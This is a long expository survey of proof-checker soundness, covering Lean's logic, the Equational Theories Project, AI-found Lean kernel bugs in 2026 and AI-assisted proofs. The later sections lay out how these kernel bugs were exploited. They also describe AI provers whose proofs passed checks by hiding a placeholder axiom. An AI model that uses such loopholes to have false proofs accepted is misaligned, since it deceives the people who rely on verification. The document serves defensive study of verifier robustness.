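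The proof translates each sentence as users of each system normally would, so Lean's natural numbers correspond to the usual natural numbers of set theory. The theorem doesn't cover statements about all functions on the real numbers, because second-order arithmetic can't express them. Bresolin and Mamino verified in Lean that set-theoretic proofs carry over to Lean. They suggest that verifying the other direction in a prover based on set theory could lead to a tool that translates Lean proofs for independent checking.

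### What a verified checker can claim

A proof in Lean can show that a checker follows Lean's rules. But if Lean is consistent, no proof in Lean can show that those rules never lead to a contradiction. Such a proof wouldn't be reassuring anyway, since an inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own consistency.

Lean can prove more limited statements about its own consistency. For any fixed number of universes, ZFC with enough inaccessible cardinals proves that the corresponding part of Lean is consistent. This is a statement of arithmetic, namely that no number encodes a derivation of a contradiction, so by Bresolin and Mamino's theorem Lean can prove it too. Lean can't prove the single statement that covers every number of universes at once. Similarly, Peano arithmetic can prove Goodstein's theorem for each starting number but not for all of them together.

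Benzmüller and Kirchner use ordinary Isabelle/HOL to prove that a version of higher-order logic without an axiom of infinity is consistent. Their model has one individual and two truth values. Gödel's second theorem doesn't prevent this, because that version is too weak to include arithmetic. To prove the version with the Dedekind axiom and choice consistent, they had to add an axiom to Isabelle that provides a very large collection of sets. John Harrison had earlier divided his proofs about HOL Light in the same way.

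The soundness proofs for the checkers con-leche and con-ron depend on set theory. Gödel's second theorem implies that a soundness proof for any checker that handles all of Lean's logic needs some assumption of this kind from outside that logic.

*Lean4Lean* reports less complete results. The correctness proofs for its four central functions, which find types and compare terms, rely on some conjectures about Lean's type theory. The proofs don't yet cover recursive types or the step that adds a new theorem to the library. The program also stops after 1,000 nested calls, because some computations in Lean's logic never end.

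### The logics compared

The table describes each logic with respect to the models in parentheses. "Decidable" means that an algorithm can determine whether any given claim is true in all of those models. The finite model property here means that every claim without a derivation has a finite counterexample.

| Logic | Sound | Complete | Decidable | Finite model property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic (all truth assignments) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
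| Equational logic (all magmas) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| First-order logic (all structures) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Peano arithmetic (the natural numbers) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Second-order and higher-order logic (standard models) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Higher-order logic (Henkin models) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Modal logic K (all frames) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine's and Thomason's modal logics (their own frames) | Yes | No | Depends on the logic | No |
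| Linear temporal logic (infinite sequences of steps) | Yes | For single formulas, but not for infinite sets of assumptions | Yes | Yes, if a finite loop counts as a finite model |
| Lean's type theory (Carneiro's set-theoretic model) | Yes, given enough inaccessible cardinals | No | No | No |

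## The Equational Theories Project, where both methods met 22 million claims

In September 2024 the mathematician Terence Tao invited the public to help settle about 22 million small claims in algebra. The claims concern the 4,694 laws about magmas that use the operation ∘ at most four times. Each claim is that one law implies a different one, which makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 claims. More than fifty people took part, including some without graduate training in mathematics, and by 14 April 2025 they had settled every claim.

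The organizers chose the topic because it suited computers, but they included every claim in it up to a fixed length. The results therefore show how derivation and counterexample search perform on claims that nobody picked to suit either method.

Lean directly checked 10,657 of the implications and 586,925 of the refutations. Ordinary programs outside Lean worked out the rest using two principles. If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C, and reversing the order of every product in both laws doesn't change whether one implies the other. The full list of answers therefore depends on these programs as well as on Lean. Bolan and colleagues note that a single Lean theorem could in principle cover the whole list, but they had not written one.

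### How the claims divided

About 37% of the claims, or 8.2 million implications, are true. About 7 million of these are trivially true because 1,496 of the laws hold only in magmas with at most one element, where every other law holds too.

Small tables refuted more than 98% of the 13,855,357 false claims. Participants tested all 4.3 billion operations on two to four elements, which took 165 hours of processor time, and found that 524 of the tables were enough to refute every claim the full set refuted. Bolan and colleagues put the number of refuted claims at 13,632,566, but their breakdown by table size adds up to 13,760,346.

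A separate experiment, which Janota and colleagues summarize, ran the theorem prover Vampire on the whole list. Vampire proved every true implication. For the false ones it tried both a search for finite counterexamples and saturation, in which the prover runs out of new consequences. Combining their counts with the project's gives the following totals:

| Result | Claims |
|---|---|
| True, and Vampire found a derivation | 8,173,585 |
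| False, and Vampire found a finite counterexample | 13,854,528 |
| False, and Vampire refuted it only by saturation | 304 |
| False, and Vampire did not settle it | 525 |

The last two rows contain the 829 claims that were hard for Vampire's search for finite counterexamples. The project showed that at least 820 false claims hold in every finite magma. No finite search can refute these, so they must all be among the 829, and at most nine of the 829 have a finite counterexample.

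People also found some claims much harder than others. Bolan and colleagues estimate that about two dozen refutations each needed its own delicate construction. The blueprint of the Equational Theories Project, a readable account of the proofs, has separate chapters on laws 677, 854, 906, 1323, 1516 and 1729. The hardest refutation showed that law 1729 does not imply law 817. It took several months and just over 4,000 lines of Lean.

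### Tools and human constructions

Participants used Vampire and an older prover, Prover9, to look for derivations, and Mace4 to look for finite counterexamples. They also used the SMT solver Z3 and MagmaEgg, a program written for the project that proves equations by replacing expressions with equal ones. Scripts translated the output of these programs into proofs for Lean to check, so nobody had to trust the programs themselves.

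Beyond four elements there are too many tables to try, so participants limited the search to operations given by a formula. One example uses the numbers from 0 to 10 with x∘y = x + 7y, keeping only the remainder after division by 11. It satisfies law 1286,

x = y∘(((x∘y)∘x)∘y),

because the right side works out to 56x + 22y, which leaves the same remainder as x. But 1∘1 = 8, so law 1286 does not imply x = x∘x.

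Other finite counterexamples took more ingenuity. In one, the elements are strings of five bits, with the ends joined to form a circle. Each bit of x∘y is the NAND of the next bit of x and the previous bit of y. This magma satisfies law 1485, x = (y∘x)∘(x∘(z∘y)), but violates law 151, x = (x∘x)∘(x∘x). If x is 10000, then x∘x is 11111, and (x∘x)∘(x∘x) is 00000. The magma has 32 elements, far too many for anyone to find it by trying tables in order.

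Derivations also sped up the search for counterexamples. Law 1518, x = (y∘y)∘(x∘(y∘x)), does not imply law 47, but the smallest counterexamples have 15 elements. Given only the two laws, Mace4 spent more than seven hours on the 11-element tables. Law 1518 implies that multiplying on the left by y∘y reaches every element, so in a finite magma it gives different results for different elements. With this fact added, Mace4 ruled out all 11-element tables in less than five minutes. Adding another consequence of the law, (x∘x)∘x = x∘x, cut the time to less than one second.

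Language models played a small part. They helped write the project's web tools and completed some lines of Lean, and ChatGPT once guessed a set of rewrite rules that settled every implication from law 3523. On most of the difficult claims, Bolan and colleagues found that publicly available models suggested nothing useful that people hadn't already thought of.

Participants also trained a small neural network to predict whether one law implies another. It was right 99.7% of the time, which means about 66,000 errors across the 22 million claims. It gave no derivation or counterexample with its predictions, so nobody could tell from its output which ones were wrong.

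### Claims that fail only in infinite magmas

One of the 820 claims that hold in every finite magma but not in general is that law 1117 implies law 2441:

- Law 1117: x = y∘((y∘(x∘z))∘z)
- Law 2441: x = (x∘((x∘x)∘x))∘x

Under law 1117, if you start with x and multiply by z on the right, y on the left, z on the right and y on the left, you get x back. In a finite magma each of these multiplications is reversible, so you also get x back if you start with y on the left and alternate in the same way. Setting y and z equal to x then gives law 2441.

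The counterexample uses the integers, with x∘y = 2x − ⌊y/2⌋, where ⌊y/2⌋ is y/2 rounded down. A short calculation confirms law 1117. Law 2441 fails at x = 1, since 1∘1 = 2, 2∘1 = 4, 1∘4 = 0 and 0∘1 = 0, but the law requires the final result to be 1. Left multiplication is not reversible here, since 0∘0 and 0∘1 are both 0.

Proof search and finite model search both fail on such claims, so Le Floch (2025) asked in *Infinite counterexamples*, a discussion among participants, which infinite counterexamples a computer could look for automatically. Matthew Bolan, another participant, suggested greedy constructions and rewrite rules, which had both already worked in the project.

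### Greedy constructions

A greedy construction fills in an infinite table one cell at a time. Petracci, in *Collaboration and Innovation in the Equational Theories Project*, illustrates it with law 1648,

x = (x∘y)∘((x∘y)∘y).

Suppose the table so far has 1∘1 = 2, 1∘2 = 3 and 1∘3 = 3, and the next cell to fill is 2∘1. The construction fills it with a new element, 4. Setting x = y = 1 in the law gives 1 = 2∘(2∘1) = 2∘4, so the construction must also set 2∘4 = 1. It then moves on to another empty cell. If it eventually fills every cell, the finished table satisfies the law.

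The law might require two different values for one cell. If some other element w also had w∘1 = 2, then 2∘4 would have to equal both 1 and w. The construction therefore follows an extra rule that two different elements never give the same result when multiplied on the right by the same element. Choosing such rules is the difficult part, because each must still hold after every later step. To refute a second law, the construction starts with a few cells that violate it, and no later step changes them.

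The refutation of the claim that law 1516 implies law 255 needs several greedy constructions, one on top of another:

- Law 1516: x = (y∘y)∘(x∘(x∘y))
- Law 255: x = ((x∘x)∘x)∘x

The first stage builds a magma on the integers with x∘y = x + f(y − x), where f is a function with f(0) = 0. Substituting this into law 1516 gives the condition

f(f(f(h)) − h) = −h for every integer h.

The construction starts with five values, f(0) = 0, f(−1) = 2, f(3) = 1, f(−10) = 20 and f(30) = 10, and adds others as needed. For example, setting f(2) = c forces f(c + 1) = 1, by the condition with h = −1. The result satisfies law 1516 but can't refute law 255, which also holds because x∘x = x for every integer x.

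The second stage adds elements that are not their own squares. Each is a triple (a, c, n), where a and c are different integers and n is a natural number. The construction defines the triple's square to be a, and also sets a∘(a, c, 0) = a. Let x be the triple (a, c, 0). Then x∘x = a and a∘x = a, so ((x∘x)∘x)∘x equals a instead of x, and law 255 fails.

The rest of the table must also satisfy law 1516. To fill a cell b∘y, where b is an integer and y = (a, c, n), the construction finds an integer d with a∘(b∘d) = b and sets b∘y = d. Law 1516 then holds for b and y, because y∘y = a. The construction also ensures that for every integer b and every triple y, infinitely many triples z satisfy b∘z = y.

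The last stage uses this supply to fill the cells x∘y where x is a triple. If the table already has x∘z = y, law 1516 requires (z∘z)∘(x∘y) = x. Since z∘z is an integer, infinitely many elements could serve as x∘y, and the construction uses one it hasn't used before.

### What formalization found

The first informal version of this proof was wrong. According to Petracci, who formalized the proof with Lorenzo Luccioli and Pietro Monticone, that version left out three rules needed for the second stage of the construction and stated a fourth too weakly. One of the missing rules was a∘(a, c, 0) = a, which the corrected proof uses to show that law 255 fails. The text also had typos and some obscure passages that turned out to be incorrect.

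The informal proof was also vague about how to produce the required infinitely many solutions without adding infinitely many values in a single step. The team found a way around this and formalized almost the whole argument, but near the end they found a deeper problem that their approach could not fix. Tao, who had designed the informal proof, rewrote it in more detail, and the team reworked the code. The final version has about 2,000 lines and took about a month of continuous work.

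Petracci thinks people could have spotted some of the mistakes without Lean but might have missed a few subtle ones. The conclusion was correct all along, so a reader who judged the argument by its result would have had no reason to look for errors. Bolan and colleagues report that people checking long lists of cases in other greedy proofs also often overlooked unusual ones.

### Infinite counterexamples from saturated provers

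When a prover saturates, it can supply an infinite counterexample without human design, as it did for laws 477 and 1426 in the section on first-order logic. Janota and colleagues modified Vampire and E to print the equations left at saturation as rewrite rules. Each rule replaces an expression with one that comes earlier in a fixed ordering, roughly a simpler one. The elements of the counterexample are the expressions that no rule can simplify.

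Their main example refutes the claim that law 118 implies law 274:

- Law 118: x = y∘((x∘y)∘y)
- Law 274: x = ((y∘x)∘y)∘y

The prover assumes law 118 and introduces two elements, a and b, that violate law 274, so that a ≠ ((b∘a)∘b)∘b. Vampire stops with 16 rules. Six of them are enough to see how the counterexample works, with p, q, r and g standing for symbols that Vampire introduced along the way:

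1. b∘a → p
2. p∘b → q
3. q∘b → r
4. (x∘y)∘y → g(x, y)
5. y∘g(x, y) → x
6. b∘r → p

Rules 1 to 3 simplify ((b∘a)∘b)∘b to r. No rule simplifies a or r, so they are different elements and law 274 fails. Rules 4 and 5 turn y∘((x∘y)∘y) into y∘g(x, y) and then into x, so law 118 holds for all x and y.

The magma has to be infinite because rule 6 makes b∘r equal to b∘a, although r and a are different. By law 118, multiplying on the left by b reaches every element, and on a finite set such an operation can't give the same result for two different elements.

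The argument that a and r are different assumes that the order of simplification never matters. If an expression could simplify to either a or r, the rules would make a and r equal. For 261 of the 304 counterexamples, a program called CSI certified that the order never matters, another called TTT2 certified that simplification always ends, and CeTA verified both certificates.

In the other 43 cases, at least one equation has no side that is always simpler, as with the commutative law. One can still use that law to replace b∘a with a∘b if the ordering puts a∘b first, but not as a general rule. In theory, these 43 sets of equations also define counterexamples.

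The project had already refuted all 304 claims, so the certificates mainly confirm known answers by a different method. They would be more valuable for a new claim with no hand-built counterexample. The researchers have not translated the certificates into Lean, which would require defining the simplification procedure there and proving again that it ends and that the order of steps doesn't affect the result.

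### How far the results apply to AI-generated claims

The project's approach to trust applies directly to AI. Its organizers accepted work from strangers and from provers that might have bugs, because Lean checked every proof, whatever its source. They also banned `native_decide` and used lean4checker to look for unexpected axioms, partly in case an AI tool submitted a proof that exploited a loophole. Searching for a derivation and a counterexample at the same time is just as useful when an AI proposes the claim.

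The project provides much less evidence about whether a formal statement means what people intended. Each law fits on one line and looks almost the same in Lean as in ordinary notation, so the project did not involve the long chains of definitions that some AI-generated theorems depend on.

Even in this simple setting, participants made mistakes when they described extra facts to a prover. In a finite magma, multiplication on the right by a fixed element reaches every element exactly when it never gives the same result twice. To state this in Prover9, one has to write "for all" separately in each half of the formula. Without that, Prover9 applies "for all" to the formula as a whole, which then says that for any x, y, z, u and v,

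"if y∘x = z∘x then y = z" is true exactly when some w satisfies w∘u = v.

Choosing y = z makes the first half true automatically, so the formula now means that right multiplication always reaches every element, which is false in many finite magmas. Bolan and colleagues admit that mistakes of this kind led to false proofs that law 677 implies law 255 in finite magmas, the one question the project left open. Prover9's reasoning was valid, but it started from an unintended assumption. In Lean, the participants would have had to prove the assumption before using it.

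The claims were also unusually short, and the methods were less successful on longer ones. In a follow-up, participants looked for single laws with eight operations that describe division in a group. They ruled out most candidates with counterexamples and other tests, leaving 213. They proved that 179 of these work and that another 21 work at least for finite magmas. For the remaining 13, provers and model finders ran for up to 10 hours per attempt and found neither a proof nor a counterexample.

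## Soundness bugs found by testing proof checkers

A proof checker is sound if it rejects every purported proof of a false statement. An attack on a checker is a search for a counterexample to its soundness, meaning a file that the checker accepts as a proof of a falsehood. In Lean, the usual target is a proof of `False`, because every other statement follows from it. Anyone can confirm a successful attack by running the checker on the file, but a failed attack does not prove that the checker is sound.

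*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) works out how much a checked theorem depends on there being no proof of `False`. If the system is consistent, any theorem of the same kind as Goldbach's conjecture, where a finite calculation can confirm any counterexample, is true. If such a theorem were false, the system could also prove the counterexample, which would make it inconsistent. More complicated theorems need the stronger assumption that the system is sound.

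A proof checker based on a consistent logic can still be unsound if the program that applies the logic has a bug. The Lean bugs below are all programming errors, and none shows that Lean's logic is inconsistent.

### Stérin's experiment

In March 2026, Stérin used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to search for proofs of `False` in several proof checkers. It found seven in Rocq, two in nanoda and one in lean4lean, but none in Lean's official kernel.

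These numbers are not a ranking of the checkers. Experts gave the model better hints about where to look in some checkers than in others, which may partly explain a high count. One bug can also lead to several proofs of `False`. Still, each checker with a positive count was unsound in the version tested, since one accepted proof of `False` is enough to show this.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

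On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, written with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. Lean's kernel and nanoda both accepted it, and the axiom audit listed no axioms. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan traced the proof to a kernel bug and reduced it to a short proof of `False`. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after his report, according to their postmortem, which skybrian quoted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a discussion on the website Tildes.

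The bug was in how the kernel handled nested inductive types. The user defines an inductive type by listing the ways to build its elements. For example, a natural number is either 0 or the successor of a natural number. An inductive type is nested if its definition puts it inside another type, as when a tree consists of a list of smaller trees. To process this definition, the kernel generates an auxiliary type, a version of lists that can hold only these trees.

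A phantom parameter is a type parameter that none of the type's fields mention. For example, a type of labeled lists might include the label in its name, as in "list of trees with label t", but not in the lists themselves. The auxiliary type that the kernel generated did not contain t, and the kernel never checked t. An attacker could replace t with an expression that broke Lean's typing rules and use it to derive `False`.

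Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug because the elaborator checks t before the kernel receives the definition. An attacker had to write a program that sent the definition directly to the kernel. Such programs are a normal part of Lean, and a proof from an untrusted source can contain one. The Lean Language Reference's release notes, *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), warn that the attack also worked against users of comparator, the tool for checking untrusted proofs.

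Nanoda did check t, but it had a different bug. A Lean expression that extracts a field from a structure includes the name of the structure's type, and nanoda did not verify that name. Kumar's proof used an expression with the wrong type name in the place that the official kernel did not check, so both programs accepted the same invalid file.

Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda's current version had fixed it a week before Gopinathan's report. An up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that both bugs were found at about the same time because models had become strong enough to find them.

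In *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, a notice to a security mailing list, Brossard (2026) used the same fault to prove 0 = 1. Replaying the proof through the kernel did not expose the error, because the replay used the same faulty code. Brossard also warned that anyone who relies on Lean to certify safety-critical software should recheck old proofs with a repaired kernel. Lean 4.32.2, dated July 28, already contained the fix, although Brossard's notice, dated August 2, wrongly stated that no stable version did.

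### Other kernel bugs in the summer of 2026

A week before the Collatz fix, Lean's developers repaired a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel checks that an ordinary definition contains no variables left over from another context, but it skipped this check for opaque declarations, which introduce constants whose definitions the kernel never unfolds. As a result, an unbound variable could be accepted as a proof of `False`.

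According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), exploiting this bug required running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, and such a program could already fake a proof in cruder ways. Comparator was not affected. OSV's *CVE-2026-72711* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, gives 4.32.2 as the first safe version, although Lean's notes list the fix under 4.32.1. The difference hardly matters in practice because 4.32.1 still had the Collatz bug.

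Lean's developers then reviewed more of the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists twelve changes, including the two fixes above. It classes five as fixes for soundness problems and one as a fix for a possible soundness problem. The rest mostly make the kernel more robust. Only two of the soundness bugs affected comparator users. One was the Collatz bug, and the other involved universe levels, the numbers Lean uses to track which universe a type belongs to. The kernel failed to recognize that some level expressions could denote the universe of propositions.

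Later in August, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three more ways to prove `False`, which he had found using the company's internal models. The fixes were released in a patch on August 21 and in Lean 4.34.0 on September 14. The Lean Language Reference notes that all three attacks need deliberately constructed input, so they matter to people who check proofs from untrusted sources but not to those who only compile their own code.

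#### Answers that depended on the order of questions

The most interesting of the three came from the kernel's test for definitional equality. This test is incomplete (see the section on proof checkers), so it can accept a = b and b = c but fail on a = c.

To save time, Lean's kernel cached successful comparisons by grouping equal terms. After it had accepted a = b and b = c, the three terms shared a group, so it also accepted a = c. But if it checked a = c first, it rejected it. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes this as a test whose result depended on earlier queries.

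Lean's rules make a and c equal if they make each equal to b, so accepting a = c was not itself a mistake. The danger was that the kernel could both accept and reject a = c while processing a single definition.

For every inductive type, the kernel generates a recursor, which lets users define functions on that type by recursion. For example, to define a function on the natural numbers, the user gives its value at 0 and a step that computes its value at n + 1 from n and its value at n. The recursor's type specifies the inputs of the step, and its computation rule supplies them. The kernel constructs the two separately.

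The attack used a definition in which one part counted as recursive only if a = c. The kernel treated that part as recursive when it built the recursor's type, but not when it built the rule. The type therefore required a step that used the function's value at a smaller element, but the rule omitted that value. Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, which preserves the attack as a test case for checkers, explains that the mismatch turns a proposition into a type with two distinguishable elements. This is a contradiction because Lean treats all proofs of a proposition as equal.

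Rechecking the exported proof with the same kernel did not catch the error, because the kernel generated the same faulty recursor each time. The repaired kernel stores each comparison result under the exact pair of terms compared, and it checks that every recursor's rules match its type. An OpenAI agent produced two exploits of the original bug, and nanoda rejected both.

#### Data extracted from a proof

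Lean treats any two proofs of a proposition as equal, so it can't let users extract data from them. If one proof contained 0 and another contained 1, and users could extract both, the equality of the proofs would imply 0 = 1. The kernel therefore has to check whether a type is a proposition before letting users extract a field from one of its elements.

Lean's kernel checked whether a type was a proposition by simplifying an expression until the answer was visible. If the simplification got stuck, the kernel treated the type as not being a proposition, when it should have rejected the expression. An attacker could use this to extract data from a proof and derive `False`. Nanoda also accepted the false proof. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean does not have the bug. They also had to repair a second copy of the faulty test elsewhere in the kernel.

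#### A counter that overflowed

The last of the three bugs was in Lean's runtime, the code that manages memory for compiled Lean programs. The runtime counts the references to each object and frees the object when the count reaches zero. The counter had 32 bits, so an attacker could create so many references that it wrapped around. The runtime could then free an object that the kernel was still using, which could lead to a proof of `False` on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. The runtime now never frees an object whose counter overflows.

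Nanoda was safe because it does not use Lean's runtime. The developers also found that some Lean releases used an old version of GMP, a library for arithmetic with large numbers, whose bugs could make the kernel accept false results in rare cases. They moved to a newer version and limited the size of numbers the kernel will compute.

### Faults outside the kernel

In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Lean's editor showed blue check marks beside it. According to *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, the company found the trick while using GPT-5.6 to review code, and the trick does not depend on a kernel bug.

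The fault was in a function that cuts a piece out of a text. For a piece starting at an extremely large position, the function's definition in Lean gave the empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole original text. The proof used ordinary evaluation to get the first result and `native_decide`, which runs compiled code, to get the second. Together, the results implied that an empty text equals a nonempty one, a contradiction from which both Fermat's theorem and its negation follow.

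The kernel correctly handled the axiom that `native_decide` added. That axiom appears in the audit, so a reader who permits only Lean's three usual axioms would reject the proof. Lean's developers fixed the memory error that caused the fault about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch within five days.

AI provers can also get past a careless check without exploiting a bug in the kernel. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) tested several models on Lean problems, then checked whether any accepted proof relied on `sorryAx`, the axiom that stands in for a missing proof. This audit removed 4 of one model's successes when it had 32 attempts per problem and 8 when it had 128. Some of these proofs compiled without containing a visible "sorry". The audit found no such proofs from two other models. The audit matters more as the number of attempts grows,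 because the model has more chances to find a loophole.

Kernels cannot catch every kind of deception. Sonny, in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, built seven small files for Lean 4.34.1, a version released after the kernel fixes. All seven compiled, although only one was an honest proof:

| Trick | Files | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading definitions or types | 3 | Only reading the statement and its definitions |
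| A false axiom or a placeholder | 2 | The axiom audit |
| Adding a theorem without sending it to the kernel | 1 | Replaying the file through the kernel |

Nanoda also accepted the three files with misleading definitions, as it should have, since their derivations were valid.

Other proof assistants have similar problems. In an online discussion that RebelPotato started, a commenter described how Isabelle can continue past a stuck proof and check later results assuming that proof will succeed. Because of this, a student once unknowingly submitted work that was almost entirely wrong. Compiling the whole file in the ordinary way would have revealed the error.

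### Several kernels or a smaller one

After the Collatz bug, De Moura argued that independent kernels still work, because the false proof needed two unrelated bugs in two programs. But he said users have to keep both programs up to date. The Lean organization promised to invest in more independent checkers and more testing. Independent checkers help because a bug in one kernel is unlikely to be present in another, according to Hindustan Times.

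The summer's bugs mostly support this, but less strongly than the number of available checkers might suggest. The table shows how other checkers performed on faults in the official kernel or its runtime.

| Fault | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked phantom parameter | Old version accepted the Collatz proof because of a separate bug | Had the same bug |
| Equality answers that depended on order | Rejected the false proofs | Rejects the arena's test case |
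| Data extracted from a proof | Accepted the false proof | Believed not to have the bug |
| Overflowing counter | Not affected | Uses Lean's runtime, so possibly exposed |

Lean4lean had the Collatz bug because Carneiro based its treatment of inductive types on the official kernel. Someone who ran the official kernel, lean4lean and an old copy of nanoda might have seen all three accept a false proof. Nanoda's failure on the extracted data is more worrying than lean4lean's because nanoda is an independent program, and programmers who implement the same complicated rules can overlook the same unusual case.

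Lawrence Paulson, one of Isabelle's creators, proposed a different remedy in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post about the Collatz proof on his blog, Machine Logic. He asked why Lean's kernel needs to handle so much. In Isabelle and HOL Light, code outside the kernel builds inductive types and recursive functions from simpler ones and proves the facts users need about them. A bug in that code can't create a false theorem. HOL Light's kernel is only about 500 lines long.

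This design would have prevented several of the summer's bugs, because HOL Light's kernel lacks the nested inductive types, automatically generated recursors and universe levels that Lean's kernel has. Its logic also has no proofs that someone could try to extract data from. But a smaller kernel still depends on a language runtime and often on an arithmetic library, so it would not rule out faults like the overflowing counter or the errors in GMP. Paulson himself points out that Isabelle has had soundness bugs.

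A small kernel also has a drawback. Lean's kernel can evaluate a recursive function directly, but HOL Light has to justify each step with its basic rules, and recording all those steps for a second checker can produce enormous proofs. De Moura's approach relies on complete proofs that anyone can export, and exporting them is easier when the kernel does more of the computation itself.

We can't infer from the summer's bug reports how Isabelle or HOL Light would have held up against the same attackers. Lean has attracted a lot of attention from AI companies, and people find more bugs where they look harder. One commenter in RebelPotato's discussion was reluctant to call either approach inherently safer but was slightly more wary of large kernels. The Lean bugs are consistent with that concern, since most were in complicated features that the kernel could in principle do without.

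*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), a polemic against automated proof, treats the bugs as evidence of a deeper flaw. It credits Terence Tao with the phrase "summer of Lean soundness bugs" and argues that one false lemma in a shared library could make every statement provable. The logical point is correct, and a false lemma would be hard to notice if thousands of later results relied on it.

The damage would not have to be permanent, however, because Lean keeps complete proofs and users can recheck an entire library after each repair. The official kernel and nanoda, both with the known bugs fixed, still accept Mathlib, so no theorem in Mathlib depends on one of those bugs. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that Alpöge's proof compiled with Lean 4.33.1, which had the fixes for all three of Selsam's attacks. That version still had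 the fault that Trail of Bits found, but the proof could not have depended on it because it uses only the three standard axioms.

### What a failed attack shows

Stérin's experiment found no bugs in Lean's official kernel, but the kernel had bugs at the time. Brossard lists every version of Lean 4 up to 4.31.0 as affected by the Collatz bug, and OSV lists every version before 4.32.2 as affected by the bug in opaque declarations. If these lists are right, both bugs were present in March, when Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a proof of `False`. Within five months, other people using newer models had found several.

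The failed search showed that this model, with the hints and time it had, could not easily break the kernel. That result is useful if the proofs to be checked come from a similar model that is not searching any harder for a way to break it. It is much weaker evidence about a stronger model or one with better advice. After the Collatz case, de Moura expected more such attacks because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

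Repeating a failed search with the same model adds less evidence that the kernel is sound than it might seem to, since the model may miss the same bug every time. Researchers could measure how often the model finds real bugs by giving it an old kernel with known bugs, without telling it what they are, and counting how many it finds. If a model found nearly all of them, its failure to find a bug in the current kernel would be better evidence of soundness than the same failure by a model that had never found any. Even then, any remaining bugs might be harder to find than the old ones, and the model might have read about the old ones during training.

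Test suites have a similar limit. The official kernel rejects all 97 invalid proofs in the Lean Kernel Arena, including the one that exploited the order of equality questions. But people wrote many such tests after the bugs were already known, so passing them doesn't rule out a new kind of attack.

A soundness proof for a checker, like the one for con-leche, can cover attacks that nobody has thought of. But con-leche runs on Lean's runtime, so a proof about its source code would not have ruled out the reference counter overflow.

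## AI proofs of famous problems and what their Lean checks covered

Three AI proofs announced in the second half of 2026 differ in how well people have confirmed that the derivation is valid, the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, and the written argument matches the code.

### The Riemann Hypothesis, November 2026

On 20 November Alpöge released a four-page note and a Lean archive in 14 parts. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that volunteers counted 175,187 files and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and found no comments. The note describes the mathematics only in fragments. Alpöge started from Stepanov's method, which proves a version of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite fields using polynomials that vanish to high multiplicity. Multiplicity has no obvious meaning for the integers, and he credits Claude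 with the decisive idea for imitating it. The work took about six weeks.

Eight days before the release, Xena had published four questions to ask about any Lean repository, particularly an AI-generated one. The Lean and Mathlib communities organized their statement of 21 November around these questions:

| Question | What the communities did |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement correct? | Relied on Mathlib's own definition, `RiemannHypothesis`, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted |
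| Does the code compile? | Collected reports from dozens of people who compiled it without errors and got the same export file |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Put the statement in a file that imports only Mathlib, then compared it with Alpöge's theorem using comparator and con-leche |
| Is the proof valid? | Ran several checkers on the exported proof |

Mathlib defines the Riemann hypothesis as the statement that every complex number s at which the zeta function is 0 has real part 1/2, except the "trivial" zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on. The definition also excludes s = 1, where the zeta function has no finite value but Mathlib has to assign one because functions in Lean need a value everywhere. The definition was in Mathlib before the proof existed, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted it to make the theorem easier to prove.

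Volunteers also combined the proof with an existing formalization to derive Robin's inequality, which is equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis. It states that

σ(n) < e^γ · n · ln(ln n) for every n > 5040,

where σ(n) is the sum of the divisors of n and γ is about 0.577. According to Maier, this combined result passed a full comparator run. The inequality doesn't mention the zeta function, so a reader who distrusts Mathlib's definition of that function can read this statement instead.

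The evidence that the derivation is valid is also strong. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), a Japanese report on Sutherland's checks, gives running times of about 28 minutes for nanoda and just over three minutes for con-leche. Lean4lean at first hit its limit on computation steps in five files but accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit.

The communities' announcement listed Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof, but Maier reports that a day later, on the morning of 22 November, the official kernel and the kernel stage of the main comparator run were both still working through the full export. By then Lean's own checker had accepted every file in a separate replay, and four other kernels had accepted the export. The independent kernels matter because some of the code skips the checks that Lean normally makes before a proof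 reaches the kernel. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture had also skipped those checks.

The certified results are a little narrower than some headlines. Alpöge also proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, and so on. However, mathematicians often use the hypothesis's name for a claim about much broader families of functions.

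Nobody can yet compare the code with a written proof, because Alpöge did not publish one. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as writing that he was presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics." Both Mint and Maier repeat his figure of more than 250,000 pages for the material he and Claude had written. IBTimes Australia reports that he later apologized for a joke about that figure, so the figure is not a reliable guide to the length of the proof.

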